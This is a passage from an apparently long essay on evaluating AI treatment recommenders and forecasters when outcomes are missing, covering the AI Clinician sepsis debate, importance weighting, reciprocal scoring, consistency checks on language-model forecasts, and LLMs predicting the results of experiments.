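Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) found the same oddity in the AI Clinician's own results. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* cites a chart in the original paper that compared several policies across the 500 candidate systems. For most of the systems, a policy of giving no fluids and no vasopressors scored higher than the doctors' actual treatment, a result that they wrote "does not pass the smell test".

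Importance sampling estimates the value of a policy of giving no drugs from patients who got no drugs, and most of them were not very ill. The weights could correct for this if there were a perfect record of how ill each patient was, but the 750 states are too coarse.

Jeter and colleagues also argued that the AI "does not get graded on the tough cases". If a patient dies even though the doctors did everything right, the death counts against the doctors, but it has almost no weight in the AI's score if the AI would have recommended a different treatment. This argument is only partly right. Survivors for whom the AI would have recommended a different treatment lose their weight too, and patients in the same state whose treatment matched the AI's recommendations count extra to make up for both. This correction fails when the matching patients are healthier than the others in their state, or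 when no patients match.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the no-drug score came from the healthiest patients but denied that the AI's score did. They argued that if it had, the AI would mostly have recommended giving nothing. Instead, it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time.

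That shows the AI did not get its high score by copying the no-drug policy, but the patients whose treatment happened to match the AI's may still have been atypical. A patient who gets a small dose of vasopressor early may have an unusually attentive doctor, or a milder illness than the records suggest. The no-drug policy works like a negative control. It should have scored badly but got a high score, so the AI's high score is weak evidence that its policy is good.

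Jeter and colleagues had built their own version of the system, using hourly steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours while their version recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues' reply is stronger here. They argued that a different system trained on different patients could not discredit theirs, and that one hand-picked case proves little. They also stressed that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" for use on patients.

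As another check, the researchers simulated 2.5 million stays under the doctors' policy, and 22.47% of the simulated patients died, compared with 22.5% of the real ones. The rates match closely, but this tests the model on the policy that produced the records. The AI's policy would put patients through courses of treatment that few real patients received.

The original paper also made a simpler argument, that patients whose doses were closest to the AI's recommendations had the lowest death rate. Gottesman and colleagues had already plotted death rates against the gap between recommended and actual doses for a policy of random doses and for a policy of no treatment, and both showed much the same pattern. Sicker patients get larger doses, and most of the doses a policy can recommend are small compared with the largest doses doctors give. The gap therefore mostly reflects how sick the patient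 was.

### Records in which chance made the choice

Websites can test off-policy evaluation much more directly, because they can randomize what they show and then actually run the new policy. Lihong Li and three colleagues at Yahoo published a well-known test in 2011, in which a computer picked the featured news story at random for some visitors to Yahoo's front page. To evaluate a new way of choosing stories, the researchers kept only the visits where the random story matched the new method's choice, and counted clicks. Their estimates were close to the click rates they measured when a method ran on live traffic.

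In 2020, the Japanese fashion retailer ZOZO released records that let anyone try something similar. During the same week, its site showed some visitors randomly chosen clothes and showed others clothes chosen by a learning algorithm. A researcher can use the random records to estimate the algorithm's click rate, then compare the estimate with the rate it actually achieved.

These tests show that the mathematics works when its conditions hold. The computer picks each story at random with a known probability, so nobody has to estimate it, and nothing about the visitor can confound the choice. Each visit also involves only one decision, so with 20 stories to choose from, about 50,000 of every million visits will match the new method.

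Randomizing the doses in a hospital would remove the confounding, but long sequences of doses would still rarely match the AI's advice. If doctors picked at random among 25 doses, only about one record in 9.8 million would match it for five steps. So the success with news stories is good evidence that off-policy evaluation works for single choices with known probabilities. An AI adviser that proposes one action at a time could create records with known probabilities by occasionally choosing at random, but this would be harder for one that proposes long plans.

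### What has happened since

Imperial College London, which led the work on the AI Clinician, planned to build up to a large randomized trial through smaller studies. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of a study registration, the first study showed batches of patient data to off-duty doctors to check whether the system was safe. The second would run it in real time at the bedside in four British intensive-care units, with 64 participants. Its planned measures included how often the system failed and whether doctors agreed with the suggested doses, but not whether the advice improved survival. Another copy of the entry lists the study's status as unknown, with a planned completion date of June 2023 and no update since February of that year. A 2026 review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, still says that such systems need prospective evaluation before hospitals deploy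 them.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used the same method, weighted importance sampling, to evaluate a newer sepsis recommender. This system finds the 100 most similar past cases and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. Across 6,928 patients, its policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' (interval 1.22 to 4.61). But among patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, it scored 2.98 points lower (−6.24 to 1.38). The second interval includes zero, so the AI may not be worse than doctors for these patients, but its advantage was significantly smaller than for other patients. The overall average would have hidden this weakness, which matters because doctors most want help with complicated patients.

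Sivaraman and colleagues then tested what happens when doctors see the advice. They gave 228 critical-care physicians descriptions of complex cases and asked them to choose a treatment. A panel of five specialists had already rated every option.

| How the treatment was chosen | Share of choices the panel rated best |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 47.1% |
| Always following the AI's recommendation | 31.8% |
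| Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation | 56.3% |

The physicians chose far better treatments than the AI recommended. They often moved part of the way towards a poor recommendation and settled on a good treatment close to it. Some said the advice made them think harder about the patient. Their gain over physicians without AI could still be due to chance, and a panel's opinion is only a substitute for knowing who would have survived.

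Even so, the experiment reveals a problem that better statistics would not solve. Importance sampling estimates how patients would fare if they always got the treatment the AI recommends. In a hospital that buys the system, doctors read the recommendation and then decide, which is a different policy. Records made before the system arrived cannot show how that policy performs, because no doctor had seen the AI's advice yet.

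### Scoring forecasts for a plan that few patients followed

The same kind of weighting can score an AI's forecasts as well as its choices. *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) uses it to estimate how accurate a forecast would be if everyone followed a given treatment plan, such as never starting a drug. Scoring the forecast only on the patients who did follow the plan could give the wrong answer, because those patients may be unusual.

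Suppose 1,000 patients have the same records at the start, and half of them then get worse. Doctors give a drug to 100 of the 500 who stay stable and to 400 of the 500 who get worse. Without the drug, 10% of the stable patients and 50% of those who get worse would die, so if nobody got it, 30% of all patients would die. But 400 of the 500 patients who don't get the drug are stable, so only 90 of those 500, or 18%, die.

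Keogh and van Geloven's method has two steps. It follows each patient only until they depart from the plan. It then weights those who remain by one divided by their chance of having stuck to the plan so far, given their history up to that point. Here the stable patients who went without the drug get a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, and the patients who got worse get a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. The Brier score becomes

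(1/N) × Σ w × (outcome − forecast)²,

with w = 0 for patients who left the plan. The table compares two models, one that gives every patient a 30% risk of death without the drug and one that gives every patient 18%.

| | Only patients who followed the plan | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate without the drug | 18% | 30% |
| Brier score of the model that forecasts 30% | 0.162 | 0.210 |
| Brier score of the model that forecasts 18% | 0.148 | 0.224 |

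The wrong model gets the better (lower) score in the unweighted comparison. Weighting gives exactly the results we would see if nobody took the drug. It also corrects the calibration test, which checks whether events happen as often as a model forecasts. Without weights, the model that correctly forecasts 30% looks far too pessimistic.

The evaluator needs more data than the models use, because the weights depend on which patients got worse and neither model takes that into account. Even with that data, hidden confounding would make the weighted scores wrong. Keogh and van Geloven ran simulations that violated their method's assumptions and found that its scores were biased, though less than the unweighted scores in 58 of 64 comparisons.

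They applied the method to 43,190 Americans who joined the waiting list for a liver transplant. Their models made two forecasts of each person's risk, within three years, of dying or becoming too ill to stay on the list, one assuming a transplant now and the other assuming no transplant at all.

| | No transplant | Transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Weighted observed events ÷ forecast events | 0.98 | 1.06 |
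| Concordance (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Improvement in Brier score over giving everyone the average risk | 66.8% | 12.0% |

Both forecasts are about right on average, but they differ greatly in concordance, which is how often the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two people has the event first. The model is fairly good at predicting who will do badly without a transplant but little better than chance at predicting who will do badly after one. A surgeon deciding who should get a liver needs the difference between the two risks, and nearly all of the model's information about that difference comes from the forecast without a transplant.

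Scoring the two forecasts separately improves on scoring only the forecast for the treatment each patient received. It still requires enough people to have followed each plan, and Keogh and van Geloven advise evaluators to consider only plans that a large enough group followed. An AI that proposes a detailed schedule of doses over several days will have too few matching patients, as the AI Clinician did. An evaluator could ask it to forecast the results of a simpler plan that more patients will have followed, such as starting vasopressors within six hours. That score would not test the AI's forecast for its own schedule.

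## Pandemic policy forecasts: scoring forecasters against each other and against themselves

Evaluators can use hospital records to score a forecast if enough patients followed the plan. A new national policy has no such records, because there is only one country to try it on. In the summer of 2020, for example, American officials might have asked how many COVID-19 deaths a federal mask mandate would prevent. They could have observed the death toll with a mandate or without one, but not both.

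### "If there is a mandate"

Forecasters can estimate how many people will die if the government adopts a mandate and how many if it doesn't. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) warn in *Reciprocal Scoring* against treating the difference as the mandate's effect, because governments are more likely to adopt mandates when an outbreak is bad.

Suppose an outbreak is equally likely to be severe, with 400,000 deaths, or mild, with 100,000. The government adopts a mandate in 80% of severe outbreaks and 20% of mild ones, and masks do nothing at all. A perfect forecaster would then predict:

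deaths if there is a mandate = 0.8 × 400,000 + 0.2 × 100,000 = 340,000

deaths if there is none = 0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 100,000 = 160,000

An official who subtracted one forecast from the other would conclude that the mandate causes 180,000 deaths. If masks prevented a tenth of deaths, the forecasts would be 306,000 with a mandate and 160,000 without one. The mandate would still appear to cause deaths, although imposing one would save 25,000 lives on average. Both forecasts are correct, but they don't predict the effect of imposing a mandate, just as a forecast for Freeciv civilizations that become republics by themselves doesn't predict the effect of making a civilization a republic. Prediction markets that take bets on each condition have the same flaw, however well informed the traders are.

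Karger and colleagues instead ask forecasters to assume that the government adopts the policy immediately and that nothing else changes at first. The severity of the outbreak then no longer affects whether there is a mandate. They subtract this forecast from a baseline forecast that makes no assumption about the policy. This understates the effect, because the baseline already includes some chance of a mandate. If a mandate would save 25,000 lives and had a 40% chance of happening anyway, the difference would be only 15,000. Asking for a third forecast, which assumes no mandate, would fix this.

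The new wording asks the right question, but if the government never adopts the policy, there is still no result to score the forecast against. (Scoring only the branch that happens also gives forecasters a reason to influence the choice.)

### Predicting other people's predictions

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to be careful and accurate should do best by trying to be accurate too.

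When forecasters are rewarded for matching each other, their answers depend on what they expect of each other. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize only if they all give the same forecast of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, the others have to do it too if they want to win. The argument also assumes that people who do the modelling expect each other to reach the same answer.

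Forecasters also have a reason to ignore anything they think the other group doesn't know, such as an article in a language few people read. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

In June 2021, the researchers tested the method on ten questions that would have answers within weeks, such as the price of oil and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three groups. In the first group, the five people closest to the actual results won $100 each. In the second, the prizes went to those closest to the forecasts of 17 "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. In the control group, a lottery decided the winners.

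The table shows the error of the median person in each group, in standard deviations of the control group's errors. Lower is better, and zero is the control group's average.

| Group | Error of central estimate | Error across the whole range | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored against results | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
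| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The two scored groups were almost equally accurate on the main measure, the central estimate (p = 0.40). When people also had to give a range, those scored against superforecasters did slightly worse than those scored against results (p = 0.03). Their improvement over the lottery group was about two-thirds as large.

This is good evidence that people try harder when someone grades them against experts, but weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring itself. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the participants had an unusually strong reason to aim for the truth, because they were predicting the forecasts of people whom the instructions described as exceptionally accurate, rather than those of a group like their own.

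### Thirteen pandemic policies

Karger and colleagues had already used the full method in August 2020, with two teams of about a dozen forecasters who had excelled in earlier tournaments. Over two weeks, the teams forecast American COVID-19 deaths, both with no special assumption about policy and under each of 13 policies, two of which were bundles of measures.

The median forecast for 2020 was 285,000 deaths without a policy change and 255,000 with a federal mask mandate, a difference of 30,000. But the median forecast of the reduction was 20,750, presumably because subtracting one median from another doesn't always give the median difference. For a $20 billion vaccine prize, subtracting the medians gives 15,000 lives saved, while the median forecast of the reduction is zero. Anyone who uses such forecasts to choose a policy should decide in advance how to combine them.

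The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Both expected the most from a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. In a survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 respondents said they had always reported exactly what they believed. Four said they had sometimes adjusted a forecast because they thought the other team might be biased.

The agreement does not show that the ranking was right. The only forecasts anyone could check were the baselines, and they were much too low. About 379,000 Americans died of COVID-19 in 2020. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000, and at least half the forecasters gave no more than a 5% chance of deaths exceeding 300,000. Deaths passed 300,000 by the end of September. The ranking could still be right, since a policy that prevents a tenth of deaths in a small outbreak also prevents a tenth in a large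 one, but the estimates of lives saved would be too low.

Later research partly supported the ranking. It also found that contact tracing and bans on large gatherings did relatively little, but it found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. The studies often defined the policies differently, so these comparisons are weak evidence for or against the ranking. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* also notes that forecasters could match a leading study simply by reading it. Two teams could also agree with each other because both had read the same study.

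A later report, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), advises treating such scores "warily, as imperfect proxies" and combining them with questions that have checkable answers.

### When the forecasters are copies

Reciprocal scoring cannot detect an error that everyone shares. Suppose each forecaster's typical error is σ, and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ. For two teams of n people,

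typical error of a team's average = σ × √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

typical gap between the teams' averages = σ × √[2(1 − ρ)/n].

The table applies this to teams of 12 whose members are typically wrong by 10 percentage points.

| Correlation between errors | Gap between the teams | Error of each team's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 0.3 | 3.4 points | 6.0 points |
| 0.95 | 0.9 points | 9.8 points |

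As the errors become more alike, the teams agree more closely but are less accurate. Judging the teams only by the gap between their forecasts would therefore mean trusting the least accurate teams most.

Copies of one AI model may well be near the bottom of the table. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B each question about share prices five times, and 95% of the answers were identical all five times. Copies that search the web vary more. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) averaged ten runs of a web-searching forecaster built on GPT-5.1 and improved its Brier score by 6.6%, so those runs must have made partly different errors. But averaging can't remove an error that comes from the model's training. Using many copies also does little to prevent missed information. If 50 copies search in exactly the same way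 and that search has a 10% chance of finding an article, there is a 90% chance that all 50 miss it.

Using models from different companies should help, but those models learn from much of the same text. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, adding more AI forecasters to a combined forecast stopped improving it at around ten and then made it worse. Either shared errors or the addition of weaker forecasters could explain this. An evaluator can estimate ρ from the models' errors on similar questions that already have answers, but ρ may differ for questions about policy effects, where the models may all rely on the same few studies.

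Shared training also undermines the theory behind such scoring. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed a market that stops at random and pays most participants according to the final forecast instead of the outcome. They prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, assuming that each participant's information is independent of everyone else's once the true answer is fixed. That assumption is false if many models have learned the same mistaken claim about masks.

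Rewarding agreement can make answers less honest. Lehmann describes an experiment in which people whose pay depended on one another's reports quickly learned to coordinate on false reports, while people paid a fixed fee were more truthful. Copies of a model might coordinate without practice, because they tend to answer the same question in the same way.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

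In 2004, the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a different solution, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. People are rewarded for accurate predictions and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

Suppose 30% of experts say a mandate would save more than 20,000 lives, but the experts predicted on average that only 15% would. That answer scores log(0.30/0.15) = 0.69. The majority's answer scores log(0.70/0.85) = −0.19, because it was less common than expected. An expert with unusual knowledge can therefore score well by reporting it, whereas reciprocal scoring would push her towards the other group's median. *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) gives a simple example of the same reasoning. If one person answers "Florida", another answers "Maine", and each expects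 the other to say "Florida", the better choice is "Maine".

If every copy of a model gives the same answer and predicts that the others will too, the truth serum gives that answer a score of log(1/1) = 0, whether it is right or wrong. Reciprocal scoring would give those copies a perfect score. The truth serum at least doesn't count their agreement as evidence, but it can't detect an error they all share.

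The mathematics assumes a large group of people who start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned. Lehmann also finds the experimental evidence weak. Most studies told people that honesty would maximise their reward without explaining why, and that assurance alone made people more honest. There is some evidence that comparing people's answers can identify the better forecasters. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) used related methods to decide whose forecasts to trust, and improved the combined forecasts across 14 sets of human predictions. However, those forecasters were people with different knowledge, not copies of one another.

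### Checking a forecaster against itself

An evaluator can also test one forecaster without outcomes or other forecasters, by asking related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent. Suppose an AI forecasts a 50% chance of event B and a 40% chance of event A if B happens. The chance of both must then be 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. If the AI forecasts 30% for both, at least one of its three forecasts is wrong.

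Treating the forecasts as betting odds shows how serious the error is. A gambler could make these three bets against the AI:

| Bet | A and B happen | Only B happens | B doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 40¢ for $1 if A happens, refunded if B doesn't | +60¢ | −40¢ | 0 |
| Pay 20¢ for 40¢ if B happens | +20¢ | +20¢ | −20¢ |
| Take 30¢ and owe $1 if both happen | −70¢ | +30¢ | +30¢ |
| **Total** | **+10¢** | **+10¢** | **+10¢** |

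The gambler wins 10 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and a set of forecasts is consistent if nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built ten checks of this kind and ran them on several language models (*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, 2024). A model failed a check if its forecasts were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed more than half of the checks that compared its forecasts for an event and its opposite.

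These rules use ordinary conditional forecasts, so an evaluator can't simply substitute forecasts of what a policy would do. In the outbreak example where masks prevent a tenth of deaths, we should expect 225,000 deaths if someone imposes a mandate and 250,000 if someone prevents one. Half of all outbreaks lead to a mandate, so averaging the two gives 237,500. The true expected number is lower, at 233,000, because governments mostly adopt mandates in severe outbreaks, where masks save more lives. A forecaster who got every number right would therefore fail a check that compared the overall forecast with this average.

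Other checks do work for forecasts of effects. The chance of more than 300,000 deaths under an imposed mandate can't exceed the chance of more than 200,000 under the same mandate. The bounds that researchers used to test the Pulse model also apply to a forecaster's own numbers. If an AI gives a 50% chance that there will be a mandate, and a 20% chance that there will be both a mandate and a high death toll, its probability of a high death toll under an imposed mandate must be between 20% and 70%.

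### Does consistency track accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score on questions that had since resolved, some from forecasting sites and some based on news articles. A positive correlation means more consistent models were also more accurate.

| Measure | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|
| P(B) × P(A given B) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
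| Limits on P(A or B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a college-level knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The 0.92 is impressive, but it is the best of ten checks on a limited selection of models. The combined score was only slightly better than an ordinary knowledge test at identifying which models forecast well. General ability may therefore explain much of the link, as it may for the Freeciv scores.

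Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger link in 2026. They asked 15 models for the chances of 14 related events, such as a share price rising by more than a certain amount the next day, and calculated the largest profit a gambler could guarantee by betting at those odds. The models' rankings for consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, which could have improved their accuracy scores.

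Consistency also depended on how the questions were asked. Adding the remark "my gut says the probability is around 70%" made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts far less consistent. Asking about all 14 events at once removed nearly all the inconsistency, probably because the model could make the numbers add up. An evaluator should therefore ask each question in a separate session, because asking them together may only test whether the model can do arithmetic.

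Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Yuan and colleagues give the example of an AI that forecasts a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least one point and a 50% chance that she wins by at least five. Moving both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the change makes it wrong.

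Paleka and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy when they adjusted a model's forecasts to pass particular checks, and the adjusted forecasts did no better on other checks. In Yuan and colleagues' newer tests, a language model asked to reconcile GPT-5.1's forecasts made them perfectly consistent but worsened their Brier score by 4%. A model trained for the task, with access to the reasoning behind each forecast, improved the score by 9.3% and removed more than 80% of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%.

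That is real progress, but the training rewarded both consistency and accuracy on questions with known outcomes. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) also reports that training a model against Dutch books improved its factual accuracy, but this training used known answers as well. Neither result shows that an AI can correct its forecasts of policy effects just by making them consistent.

### Consistent and wrong throughout

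A forecaster who always says 50% passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks. A more informative set of forecasts can also pass while being wrong everywhere, as in this invented example:

| Event | Forecast | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| The government adopts a mandate | 50% | 80% |
| More than 300,000 deaths, if it does | 40% | 70% |
| More than 300,000 deaths, if it doesn't | 20% | 50% |
| A mandate and more than 300,000 deaths | 20% | 56% |
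| More than 300,000 deaths | 30% | 66% |

Every forecast is wrong by at least 30 points, but the forecasts are fully consistent with each other, and no gambler could guarantee a profit by betting on them. Copies of the same model would also agree on them.

The forecaster could add that imposing a mandate would cut the chance of more than 300,000 deaths from 35% to 25%, or that it would raise the chance from 25% to 35%. Either claim is consistent with all five forecasts, so an official can't use the checks to decide whether to impose the mandate.

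## Language models that predict the results of experiments

Nobody ran a randomized experiment on a federal mask mandate, but researchers have run them on thousands of smaller actions. An evaluator can describe a randomized trial to a language model without giving the result, ask for the outcome in each arm, and subtract one prediction from the other. She then compares this predicted effect with the measured one. (Researchers use trials in a similar way to test statistical methods, but those methods work from records of the people involved. A language model has only the description and whatever it learned in training.)

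### Simulating 70 survey experiments

For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. They had GPT-4 play many different Americans. It read what each group of participants had read and answered the same questions. The predicted effect was the difference between the groups' average simulated answers.

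The effects GPT-4 predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, which was at least as high as the correlation for human forecasters. Some of these experiments might have been described in GPT-4's training data, so the researchers also scored it separately on studies that were still unpublished when it was trained. The correlation for those studies was 0.90, so GPT-4 was not just reproducing results from its training data.

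*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts of one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the results was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, 2026) is an expanded version of the study of 70 experiments. It also covers 15 "megastudies", which test many interventions at once, with 606 effects in total. The 2024 version covered nine, with 346 effects. Correlations were lower for the megastudies than for the 70 experiments, but comparable to those of pooled experts. One plausible reason for the lower correlations is that the interventions in a megastudy usually all aim at the same outcome, so a model's predictions don't benefit from information about which outcomes are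 easier to change.

The *Nature* version also reports that the predicted effects were systematically too large. The economist Steve Bickley writes in a commentary on it that they were about twice the size of the real effects.

### The right order and the wrong size

Multiplying all the predictions by four doesn't change their correlation with the results, so predictions can correlate well with the results and still be the wrong size. The table illustrates this with four invented messages and their effects on support for a policy, in percentage points.

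| Message | Measured effect | "Exaggerated" predicts | "Rough" predicts | "Zero" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| **Correlation with measured effects** | | **1.0** | **0.6** | **none** |
| **Average squared error** | | **67.5** | **1.0** | **7.5** |

Exaggerated's predictions correlate perfectly with the actual effects, but their squared error is nine times that of predicting no effect every time. A campaign that only wants to know which message works best should use Exaggerated. But if a message is worth its cost only when it moves support by at least four points, a campaign relying on Exaggerated would approve all four messages and lose money on three.

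If every prediction is exactly twice the true effect, each error is as large as the effect itself, so the squared error is the same as if every prediction were zero.

If a model consistently exaggerates, an evaluator can divide its predictions by the factor found in past experiments. This correction works only if the same factor applies to the new action.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

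If no trial exists, checking whether the simulated people answer like real ones can also mislead, because a model with more accurate answers can predict the effect less accurately. Suppose one model overstates support for a policy by 10 points, both among people who read a message about it and among people who did not. Its answers are off by 10 points, but its predicted effect is exactly right because the errors cancel. A second model is right about the people who did not read the message and 10 points too high for those who did. If the two groups are the same size, its answers are off by only 5 points on average, but its predicted effect is off by 10.

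In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) found this problem in a trial that tested 11 messages about climate change on 59,508 participants in 62 countries. They compared three language models with two simple regression models fitted to real answers. The errors are in points on a 100-point scale.

| | Error in individual answers | Error in average effects |
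|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Regression models | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |

Li and Ji then chose the method of prompting the language models that gave the most realistic answers for people who had seen no message. This method gave the model examples of similar real people. It made the predicted effects of the messages less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For one model's predictions of whether people would act to help the environment, the error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2.

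The models seem to overstate the link between being persuaded and acting. Among the real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11. Among the participants one model simulated, it was 0.39, and some prompts raised it further.

All three models were small and have since been overtaken, so these error sizes are weak evidence about current models. But the invented example doesn't depend on the model, and an evaluator should still score effects directly wherever she can, whichever model is used.

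### Newer models against simple baselines

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested much stronger models. She gave them plans that economists had filed publicly before running their studies, nearly all of which were randomized experiments, and asked directly for the size of each effect. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first appeared in 2026. To compare effects on different outcomes, such as wages and school attendance, she divided each effect by the standard deviation of its outcome.

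Most effects in economics are small, so an average error of only 0.1 standard deviations doesn't by itself show that a model predicts well. Vivalt therefore compared the models with two baselines that require no knowledge of the study. One always predicts zero, and the other predicts the average effect in the remaining papers. The table gives average squared errors for papers released since May 2026.

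| Forecaster | All 862 questions | 538 questions, chance error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Average of the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |

The last column accounts for a trial's result being only an estimate. As with a single playthrough of Freeciv, chance adds to every forecaster's squared error. On average, it adds the square of the trial's standard error, so Vivalt subtracted that amount wherever she knew the standard error. After this correction, GPT-6 Astra's squared error on those questions was 62% lower than that of always predicting zero.

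The forecasts were also about the right size. The slope of the line relating forecasts to results was between 0.86 and 0.90 for the three newest models (1 would be ideal). The models' uncertainty ranges were mostly accurate too. Their 80% ranges contained the result 75–83% of the time, except for GPT-5.1 at 65%, and forecasts with wider ranges had larger errors. A ministry with money for one trial could use those ranges to decide which programme most needs testing.

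This is a large improvement on the older results, but the forecasts are still rough. Astra's typical error, the square root of its error in the first column, is about 0.15 standard deviations, while the effects had a typical size of 0.20. The baselines are also easy to beat. Harder baselines would be economists' forecasts on the same questions, or the model's own forecasts with the treatment hidden. When Koyun hid the drug in medical trials, the model still predicted the results much better than the average of earlier trials did.

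### Had the models seen the results?

A model that has read a paper can report its result without forecasting anything. The usual precaution is to use only results released after the model's training ended, but companies' stated cutoff dates are unreliable, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. One version of GPT-4o officially knew nothing after October 2023. When the researchers told it that its knowledge ended in November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. (They concede that it might have guessed, because newspapers had discussed a visit in October.)

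A model limited to searching old web pages can still pick up hints of later events, because the search engine ranks those pages using more recent data. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, pages about the city's virology institute featured prominently.

Vivalt gave her models no search tools. She also looked for earlier mentions of each result in talks, abstracts and news reports, and dropped the whole paper if she found one. She asked the models to flag any result they recognised. They flagged none in the papers she kept but some in the papers she had dropped, so this check can detect at least some leaks.

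Her last check is the most convincing. If some papers' results had leaked, the models should have forecast those papers suspiciously well, so she removed the best-forecast papers one by one, up to about half of them. Every model still beat the average of the other papers on what remained. The test is strict because it also removes papers that the models forecast well without any leak.

### Which experiments get run

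Researchers usually test ideas that they expect to work, and Vivalt's sample contains relatively few harmful effects. If 80% of published trials found the effect the researchers hoped for, a model that always predicted success would be right 80% of the time.

In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested models on experiments carried out in everyday settings instead of surveys. *The AI interviewer*, a paper on automated interviews, gives the models' accuracy as about 78% across 276 economics experiments. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the most common result occurred, because it could reflect real skill or a habit of predicting success. *Simulating Public Opinion* adds that accuracy was worse for studies of gender and for non-Western settings.

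Researchers also choose what to report. Vivalt's 14,103 questions came from the plans, before anyone compared them with the papers. Only about one in ten ended up in the main sample, mostly because the papers had no clearly matching number. If authors tend to leave out disappointing outcomes, an optimistic forecaster would have done worst on the missing questions.

Average effects may also be easier to predict than differences between people. *The AI interviewer* reports that GPT-4 was used to simulate 154 psychology experiments. The simulations reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are cases where one factor changes the effect of another. An adviser deciding who should get a treatment needs to predict interactions.

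### Will this research idea work?

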